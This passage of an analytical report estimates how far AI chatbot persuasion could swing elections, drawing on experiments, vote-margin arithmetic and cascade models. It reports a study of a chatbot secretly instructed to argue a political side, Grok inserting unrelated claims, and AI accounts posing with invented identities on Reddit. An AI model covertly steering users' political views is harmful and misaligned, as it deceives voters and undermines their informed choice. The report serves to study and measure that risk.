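| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures overstate what one chatbot does alone, because each compares two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. Compared with people's own answers before the conversation, the chatbot for Harris raised her share by 2.1 points and the one for Carney raised his by 5.0. Facts mattered here too, as the effect of the chatbot for Poilievre fell by 6.9 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

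A conversation with a recent model moves people more than a typical campaign advertisement does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 Americans. In the first of their two experiments, one conversation raised the share who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 percentage points, while a video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 14 points and an advertisement raised it by about 6, though the advertisement's figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

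That earlier study, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, found chatbots no more persuasive than advertisements. The 2026 paper attributes the change to the newer models' greater capability. But the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words per conversation against 281, and the extra information may account for some of the gain.

### AI against expert human persuaders

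In June 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments comparing AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table gives effects on a 0–100 agreement scale, relative to a non-political chat.

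| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, debaters spent another eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Without the limit, it wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasiveness fell to that of a coached debater.

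So the AI's advantage depended on people reading a lot of text about one subject. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers say such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

### How quickly the effects fade

An election may come weeks or months after a conversation, and much of the effect fades by then. In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on preferences between Harris and Trump remained after a month. In a 2025 experiment on immigration, Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the effect remained after five weeks, and that the effect of a video by a human advocate faded at almost the same rate.

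The longest follow-up is from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

An effect measured minutes after a conversation is therefore close to its maximum. It is a better estimate for a conversation the day before a vote than for one months earlier. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments mostly tested single conversations.

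### Changing minds and prompting action

Many threshold harms depend on what people do, such as voting or withdrawing money, and changes in opinion may not predict those actions well. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

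The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With so few data points, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The pattern is clearer for the strategy of giving information about the issue, which was the best of the eight at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

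One reason may be that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among its own candidate's supporters, with no detectable change among the other candidate's supporters. An AI system could therefore change the number of signatures or votes by getting supporters to act, even if a survey showed no change in opinions.

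AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In their contest between AI and professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The same caution applies to petitions, which take a minute to sign and cost nothing.

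### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments presented people with a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its operator has secretly told it to take a side.

They built a service much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on the model DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user preferred. They invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the service for at least four weeks, so that they would be familiar with it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three arms:

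- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income as part of the final survey.

The covert chatbot could add a sentence or two supporting its side only when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation. Participants in every arm earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

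At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about a basic income. The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069). The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), which is about half a point on the five-point scale, or 12% of its length. That is roughly as persuasive as the conversations in the British experiments.

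To get figures in percentage points, the researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting support as a vote in favor and any other answer as a vote against. The covert chatbot produced a shift of 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

Weekly surveys found no detectable covert effect in any of the seven weeks they covered, and no sign of one building up. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the end but dropped it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect on views of a basic income lasted.

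### Why the covert effect was small

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert arm to see a basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. To give the subject more chances to come up, they then gave participants in all three arms an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy. Even so, 40% of the covert arm saw no mention of a basic income in the whole eight weeks.

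Low reach explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert arm made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the hidden instructions had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people reached was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The open conversation's effect was still about five times as large, so reach accounts for a factor of about two and the effect on each person reached for a factor of about five.

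The most likely reason for the fivefold difference is that the covert message was much shorter. The sentences that named a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the covert condition, compared with 212 in the open condition. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't make the many claims that made AI persuasive in the other experiments.

The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both averages are low, so we can infer little from this about the effect of 20 or 50 such conversations.

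The covert effect may also have faded by the time the researchers measured it, which was up to eight weeks after an argument. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. But these people were not a random group and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

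The models were capable persuaders. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In an earlier trial on the service itself, the instructions were hidden but the subject was sure to come up. Participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on a basic income, so secrecy alone was evidently not the main obstacle to persuasion. That effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

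### What users noticed

Participants were never told which side the chatbot was on, but some sensed that it had one. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, those in the covert arm rated their chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried covert persuasion could drive away customers.

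The reaction was mild, though. Each of these differences is a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and participants in the covert arm did not trust the service detectably less or use it less during the eight weeks. A company that cared enough about the outcome might accept this reaction.

A more forceful effort would probably be more noticeable. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on how much it tried to persuade them. In May 2025, the public noticed almost at once when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Suspicion can also weaken the message. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among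 economists on common misconceptions, it was less persuasive to people who thought it politically biased.

### Limits in both directions

Velez and colleagues list reasons why real covert persuasion might achieve less than theirs did, and reasons why it might achieve more.

The researchers chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They would expect a smaller effect on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. Their payments and suggested questions also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

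On the other hand, the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained. They changed only its instructions, while a company could also feed its chatbot slanted sources or train the model to persuade, which raised persuasiveness in some of the 2025 experiments. Participants had used the service for only about a month before the covert phase began, so they may have trusted it less than people trust an assistant they have had for years. They also knew the study might expose them to persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

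A company could also make its chatbot lean left or right on every subject instead of arguing about one. That would give it many more opportunities to persuade users, but it would also change many more answers, so outside auditors who periodically asked the chatbot the same questions would have more chances to detect the slant.

### From conversations to users

Multiplying an effect by reach is a sound way to estimate the effect per user, but only if the effect was measured in people who received the message in the form and at the time they would receive it in real life. For the covert chatbot, multiplying a survey experiment's result by a guess at reach would have given 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times what the researchers found.

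Reach is also easy to misjudge, because companies tend to report shares of conversations rather than shares of people. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If the election conversations were spread evenly among users who have ten conversations a week, or 80 in eight weeks, about a third of those users would have at least one in that time.

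In practice, the same people return to a subject repeatedly. The covert chatbot mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of its conversations, and its users had about 65 conversations each. If every conversation had been equally likely to include a mention, about 90% of users would have seen at least one, but only 60% did. People who often raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

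Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 by conventional methods. They still judged conventional campaigning much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk with a political chatbot, however much a campaign pays. The estimate predates the models that outperformed campaign advertisements.

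Linch considers the same mismatch between experiments and daily life, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. This personal judgment gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the laboratory results. Linch also describes a case outside the laboratory that suggests AI is more persuasive than that. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, some with invented identities such as a rape victim or a trauma counselor. The accounts appear to have been more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's human users. People post their opinions on that forum to have them challenged, so the researchers didn't have to wait for a chance to argue.

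## Could effects of that size decide an election?

Persuasion experiments measure people's answers to a survey, while elections count votes. How far an effect measured in one carries over to the other depends on

- reach, the share of voters who have the persuasive conversations at all
- how many of those voters are open to persuasion in this contest
- how much of the effect remains on polling day
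- whether the conversations all push in the same direction
- what rival campaigns do to win the same voters back
- how close the contest already was.

The first five determine how far the vote moves. The last determines whether that matters, through the density at the threshold.

A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so

change in the margin = 2 × reach × average shift among the voters reached, as it stands on polling day.

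Someone persuaded to vote instead of staying home changes the margin by only one vote, so for effects on turnout the 2 drops out.

### A worked example

The inputs here are all assumptions. Suppose 10% of voters use a chatbot that favors one candidate, and that by polling day it has raised the candidate's support among them by 1 percentage point, the same size of shift that Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot produced in views on a basic income. One voter in a thousand then switches, and the candidate's margin improves by 0.2 points. Suppose also that the forecast of the margin follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4 points.

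| Forecast for the favored candidate | Chance of winning without the push | Increase from the push |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 4 points behind | 15.9% | 1.2 |
| 8 points behind | 2.3% | 0.3 |

A push of that size changes the winner in about one toss-up in 50, and in about one contest in 350 where the candidate it helps trails by 8 points. Even a 2% chance of a different government is serious for a country.

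Doubling either the reach or the shift doubles the increase in the candidate's chances of winning. The one-point shift is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. In a toss-up, that range corresponds to anything from a 3-point fall in the candidate's chances to a 7-point rise.

The answer is similar for open persuasion, although the inputs differ. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 points. If 8% of voters had one such conversation on the eve of an election, all with chatbots supporting the same candidate, and every voter gained came from the rival, the margin would move by about 0.34 points. That would raise the candidate's chance of winning a toss-up by 3.4 percentage points. If the conversations took place a month earlier and a third of the effect remained, the increase would be only 1.1 percentage points.

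### Pushes in opposite directions

The covert chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held. This is a sensible way to measure persuasion, because everyone has room to move, but it wouldn't change who wins a vote. If voters are evenly split and 1% of each side switches, the totals don't change. If they are split 60 to 40, the larger side loses 0.6 points and gains 0.4, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 19.6. A chatbot that switched the same small share of each side would bring contests slightly closer to a tie, but the smaller side would never overtake the larger.

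In the experiment, people who had opposed a basic income moved toward it by 0.057 standard deviations, while people who had supported it moved away by only 0.022. Velez and colleagues link this difference to how much more naturally the chatbot could fit arguments in favor into conversation. Of the people assigned to hear those arguments, 65% saw a basic income mentioned, compared with 56% of those assigned to hear the case against. So the two shifts might not have fully cancelled out in a real vote, leaving some net movement toward a basic income.

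A company that wanted one side to win would argue for that side with all its users. In a close contest, about half of them would already support that side, so persuading them would gain no votes. If the other half moved by 1 point, the average shift across all users would be about half a point, and the 2-point increase in the worked example would fall to about 1 point. The company might recover some of that by getting existing supporters to vote, since the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American experiment made supporters of the candidate they argued for more likely to say they would vote.

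Rival campaigns cancel out more of the effect. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone a model persuades will probably also meet persuasion in the opposite direction, especially during an election campaign, and that whatever led the person to their original view is likely to influence them again. Two parties with equally good chatbots and equal reach could each move thousands of voters and leave the margin unchanged. An experiment that compares one chatbot with no persuasion can't detect this cancellation.

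The cancellation is weaker if one side adopts the technology first, or if most voters use the same company's model and it leans one way. The cancellation may also fail in contests too minor to attract much campaigning.

### What it costs to reach voters

A campaign has to find voters before they can talk with its chatbot. Chen and colleagues, who include the cost of this step, estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with conventional methods. This appears to favor AI, but the estimate depends heavily on two assumptions.

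In their experiment on college tuition for immigrants, a chatbot and a video both raised support by about 13 points at first and about 5 points a month later. For the video, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would carry over to a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At the 2024 election price of about 5 cents a viewing, that comes to about $100 per persuaded voter.

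The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a site for paid survey takers, cost $2.39. They then assumed the chatbot would keep its full 5-point effect.

The paper therefore counts 1% of the advertisement's measured effect and 100% of the chatbot's. It acknowledges this choice, which determines which method comes out less expensive. With the median expert's figure of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect were counted too, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 persuade better and would reduce the chatbot's cost, but hardly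 by the factor of seven needed to bring even the most favorable estimate down to $7.

The numbers of voters involved are also small. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a conversation with each of them would yield an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Concentrating on the closest states would help a campaign, but less than one might expect. In 2020, Joe Biden's leads in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin added up to about 43,000 votes, and losing all three states would have left the Electoral College tied. That would have taken about 21,500 Biden voters switching to Donald Trump, spread across the three states in proportion to Biden's leads. If all of the roughly 18 million adults in those states had seen the advertisement and responded at the same rate,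 the chatbot would have persuaded about 8,000. That figure is generous, because it assumes that people change their choice of president as readily as their view on tuition fees.

### Voters who start the conversation themselves

An AI company doesn't have to pay for conversations that its users start. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using one for information about the midterms. On the service that Velez and colleagues ran, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

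The share of American conversations with Claude that touched on elections or voting rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day, when their effects had the least time to fade before people voted. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in late September about 5.75% of these conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% on elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day those shares were about 10% and more than 5%.

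Most of these users wanted facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes research presented at a meeting just before the midterms. It reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined queries to Grok and ChatGPT and found that 5% to 18% were political, with far more factual questions than requests for a judgment. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that people look for information rather than recommendations.

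This is only partly reassuring. In the experiments on 707 issues, models persuaded best when they packed their answers with factual claims, so a slanted chatbot has a good opportunity to persuade a user who asks where two candidates stand on taxes. On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) also reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

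False information about voting can keep people from voting without changing anyone's mind. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Mistakes scattered at random among voters would take votes from both sides and mostly cancel out. But accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If Spanish speakers in a district lean toward one party, errors that keep them from voting hurt that party, although nobody intended it.

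NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that people did sometimes ask for help in choosing. Anthropic found that they were much more likely to do so in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A chatbot's answer should also have the most influence in these contests, as it did in the Massachusetts ballot-measure experiment, because voters have few firm opinions and may see little campaigning.

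Suppose 3% of voters in a judicial race ask the same chatbot for advice and its answer moves them 10 points toward one candidate. The margin changes by 0.6 points, three times as much as in the worked example. But pollsters rarely survey judicial races, so forecasts of the margin are less certain. If the forecast's standard deviation is 10 points, the chatbot's answer adds 2.4 percentage points to the candidate's chance of winning a race expected to be tied, only slightly more than in the worked example. These figures are again assumptions, and nobody has measured the reach of chatbots in such a race.

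### How close elections get

The table lists some famously close votes.

| Contest | Winning margin in votes | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US president, Florida, 2000 | 537 | 0.009 |
| Colombian peace referendum, 2016 | about 54,000 | 0.4 |
| Quebec independence referendum, 1995 | about 54,000 | 1.2 |
| Polish president, 2025 | about 370,000 | 1.8 |

A shift of 0.2 points toward the losing side would have changed the result in Florida, and with it the presidency, but not any of the other results. In Poland, the shift would have had to be about nine times as large.

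The US House of Representatives gives a fairer picture than a list of close elections, because all 435 seats are up for election every two years. A Republican won a seat in Iowa by six votes in 2020 and another in Colorado by 546 votes in 2022, and a Democrat won one in California by 187 votes in 2024. In each of those years, at least one seat was decided by less than 0.2 points, but at least 400 were decided by much more. A shift in votes also changes the winner only if it favors the candidate who would otherwise have lost, so a shift toward the Republicans would not have changed the result in Iowa or Colorado.

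### Parties near the minimum for seats

Many countries that allocate seats in proportion to votes exclude parties below a legal minimum, often 5% of the vote. A party's expected result can be close to this additional threshold even when it is clear which party will come first.

In Germany's election of February 2025, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance won 4.98% of the vote, missing the 5% minimum by about 9,500 votes out of nearly 50 million, so it got no seats through the party vote. The conservatives and Social Democrats then formed a government with 328 of the 630 seats, 12 more than they needed. If the Alliance had cleared the minimum, some of its seats would have come from those two parties, and they would have fallen short of a majority.

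Only the party's own share of the vote matters at such a threshold, so the factor of 2 for the margin doesn't apply. If a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and moves 1 in 100 of them to a small party, the party gains 0.1 points. Forecasts for small parties are also uncertain by fewer percentage points. If the party's expected share is exactly at the 5% threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 point, that gain raises its chance of entering parliament by 4 percentage points, twice the increase in the two-candidate toss-up.

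Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tamper with a Parliament*, calculated how much a perfectly planned campaign could gain from such rules. Using data from real elections, they looked for the fewest votes that would have to move to give a chosen party more seats. When another party stood just above the legal minimum, moving 0.25% of the votes sometimes gained the chosen party 4.4% or even 12.5% of all seats, because it pushed the other party out of parliament and freed all its seats for the rest. They found a similar jump when the aim was to take seats from a party and a few votes could lift another party from just below the minimum into parliament.

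Their planner knows every vote and can choose which ones to change, while an AI company or campaign has only forecasts and persuades whoever happens to listen. Bredereck and colleagues found that simpler strategies often needed 1.2 to 3 times as many votes as the best one, and in some cases more than 6.5 times as many. The figures of 4.4% and 12.5% are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what persuasion would do.

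The number of districts also matters. When the researchers cut it to a quarter, a party sometimes needed more than 3.5 times as many moved votes to gain the same seats. A country with many districts has many local thresholds, so a planner can pick the districts where the next seat takes the fewest moved votes.

### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Experiments give the first reason for concern. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes tests in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposing voters by 10 points or more. Models have since become more persuasive, and more people consult them. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people rely more on chatbots, including around elections.

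The elections held so far give little sign of large effects. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence from 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that political messages have small persuasive effects and probably will continue to, whoever or whatever writes them. In the September 2026 essay, Simon adds that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder still. Simon contributed to both pieces, so they aren't independent.

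Tadepalli looked for effects in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one. An effect of 0.2 points is a twentieth of the polling error, too small to distinguish from it. Republicans might also have lost by slightly more without the advertisements. The spending figure is weak evidence about chatbots that talk with voters, because it covers advertisements made with AI, many of which presumably replaced ones that people would have made.

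Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they measure reach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes several campaigns that tried AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 2 or 3 of every 1,000 people targeted. Even if each long conversation had the 10-point effect seen in a good experiment, the texts would have moved the vote among the targeted group by only 0.02 to 0.03 points. One campaign can't represent all of them, but a reply rate ten times as high would still leave the effect at a few tenths of a point.

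Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and several faked replies to their own posts. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones may be easier to catch.

### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Intelligence documents released afterwards described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. On December 6, before the second round finished, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared funding and the manipulation of voters, including through the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

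Online manipulation may have changed the result of Romania's election, which is often cited as an example, but nobody measured the effect on votes. The documents described accounts, payments and activity on TikTok, which are at most evidence of how many people the campaign reached. They could not establish how many of Georgescu's voters would have chosen someone else without it. His late rise in support shows that something influenced voters, and the campaign is one of several possible causes. The court did not need to settle this, because it was ruling on whether the election had been fair and lawful.

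The top two candidates advance to the second round. Georgescu came first with 22.9%, and Elena Lasconi came second with 19.2%, about 2,700 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu would have missed the second round without the campaign only if it had supplied nearly 4 points of his share, or about one in six of his votes. But almost any influence that took more votes from one of the other two than from the other could have decided which of them joined him.

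The Romanian case therefore doesn't show whether a one-point shift decides elections. An assessor who counted it as a proven case or a false alarm would be assuming that the effect they want to estimate was real or that it was zero.

### Many contests a year

People use a global chatbot during hundreds of elections a year. Suppose the push in the worked example applies to 10 toss-ups and to 100 contests in which the candidate the chatbot favors trails by 8 points. On average, it changes 0.2 results among the toss-ups and 0.28 among the others. The less competitive contests contribute more in total because there are ten times as many of them. If the contests are independent, the chance that at least one result changes is about 38%, even though the chance of changing any particular result is at most 2%.

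Contests on the same day are not independent. Polls in 2026 were off in the same direction in many key races, and shared errors like these make changed results cluster. The average number of changed results stays the same, but the chance of at least one is lower than 38%, and the chance of several is higher.

An election official in one country should use the figure for that country's contest, but a company whose model is used by voters everywhere should add up the figures for all the contests. That total counts a village council election the same as a presidential one, so the company also has to weight each contest by what is at stake.

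One changed seat in a legislature usually leaves the same party in control. But control is also a threshold, and occasionally a single district determines whether a party has a majority. In 2017, a race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in an exact tie, at 11,608 votes each. Officials drew the Republican's name from a bowl, which gave the party 51 of the 100 seats.

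## When does a small push spread from person to person?

The election estimates counted each persuaded voter once. But people copy one another, so when one voter changes sides, a friend may follow. A cascade is a chain in which each person who acts makes others more likely to act. It can make the total effect of a small push much larger than its direct effect.

In the simplest case, how far a push spreads depends on R, the average number of other people each persuaded person goes on to persuade. A push of size d grows to d + dR + dR² + ..., which adds up to d/(1 − R) if R is below 1. A one-point shift becomes 1.25 points when R is 0.2 and 10 points when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the push keeps spreading until there is no one left to persuade.

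This assumes that every convert is equally persuasive, regardless of what others do. In practice, many people wait until several others have acted, so the size of the initial push is a much weaker predictor of the result.

### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

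If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

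The average threshold does not determine the outcome of a cascade. In the crowd with one rioter, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would start a riot of 100. Lowering the thresholds of the 50 most cautious people by 10 each would move the average 500 times as far, but the crowd would still have only one rioter because nobody would have a threshold of 1.

A short equation gives the final number of rioters for any crowd. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r is rioting now, F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold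 is still 25.

A change in the average threshold can also tip a crowd that is already close to tipping. By the same equation, a crowd with a standard deviation of 12 settles at about four rioters, but lowering its average threshold from 25 to 24.6 makes nearly everyone riot. With a standard deviation of 8, the average would have to fall to about 18. An assessor who knows only that some influence lowers thresholds by half a point can't tell which kind of crowd it will affect.

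Even perfect knowledge of a city's population would not be enough to predict whether a particular crowd will riot. If thresholds in the city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 gather at random, 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds will produce at most one rioter, even though the city's average threshold never changes.

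### Why most pushes die out

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) instead places people in a network where each person sees only their neighbors and acts once a certain fraction of them have acted. If that fraction is 18%, someone with five neighbors acts as soon as one of them does (20%), but someone with six needs two to act first, since one is only 17%.

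Watts calls people vulnerable if a single neighbor is enough to move them. One adopter can set off a cascade across a large network only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through it. Let pₖ be the share of people with k neighbors, ρₖ the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbors. The cluster exists if

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z.

Dividing both sides by z gives a condition much like R > 1. The left side is then the average number of new people a push can reach after following one link, counting zero when that link leads to a stable person.

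A small push can fail to spread because people have too few links to pass it on, or because they have so many that one neighbor is too small a share of the total to influence them. If people change when at least 18% of their neighbors have, large cascades occur only when people have about one to six neighbors on average.

Near the upper end of that range, Watts ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 people and one initial adopter. In 999 of them the behavior died out quickly. In the other, it spread to almost the whole network, because once the vulnerable people had adopted, the rest could see several adopters at once. Averaged over all the simulations, that cascade adds about one adopter per simulation, which is unlike either outcome. Someone who had watched a few hundred failures would have thought the network was stable, and nothing about the initial push that succeeded would have warned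 them otherwise.

Watts's model uses random networks, but real friendships are more clustered. Watts also lacked data on the sizes of real cascades to test the predictions against. The model shows how a rare, huge cascade can follow from an ordinary push, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how often that happens in a particular society.

### Does an early lead last?

Researchers can't rerun history to see whether a song or a political idea would catch on again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by creating several histories at once. They let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into separate groups,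 called "worlds", and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight worlds, all starting with zero downloads.

Popular songs were more popular in each of these worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's market share varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both differences grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

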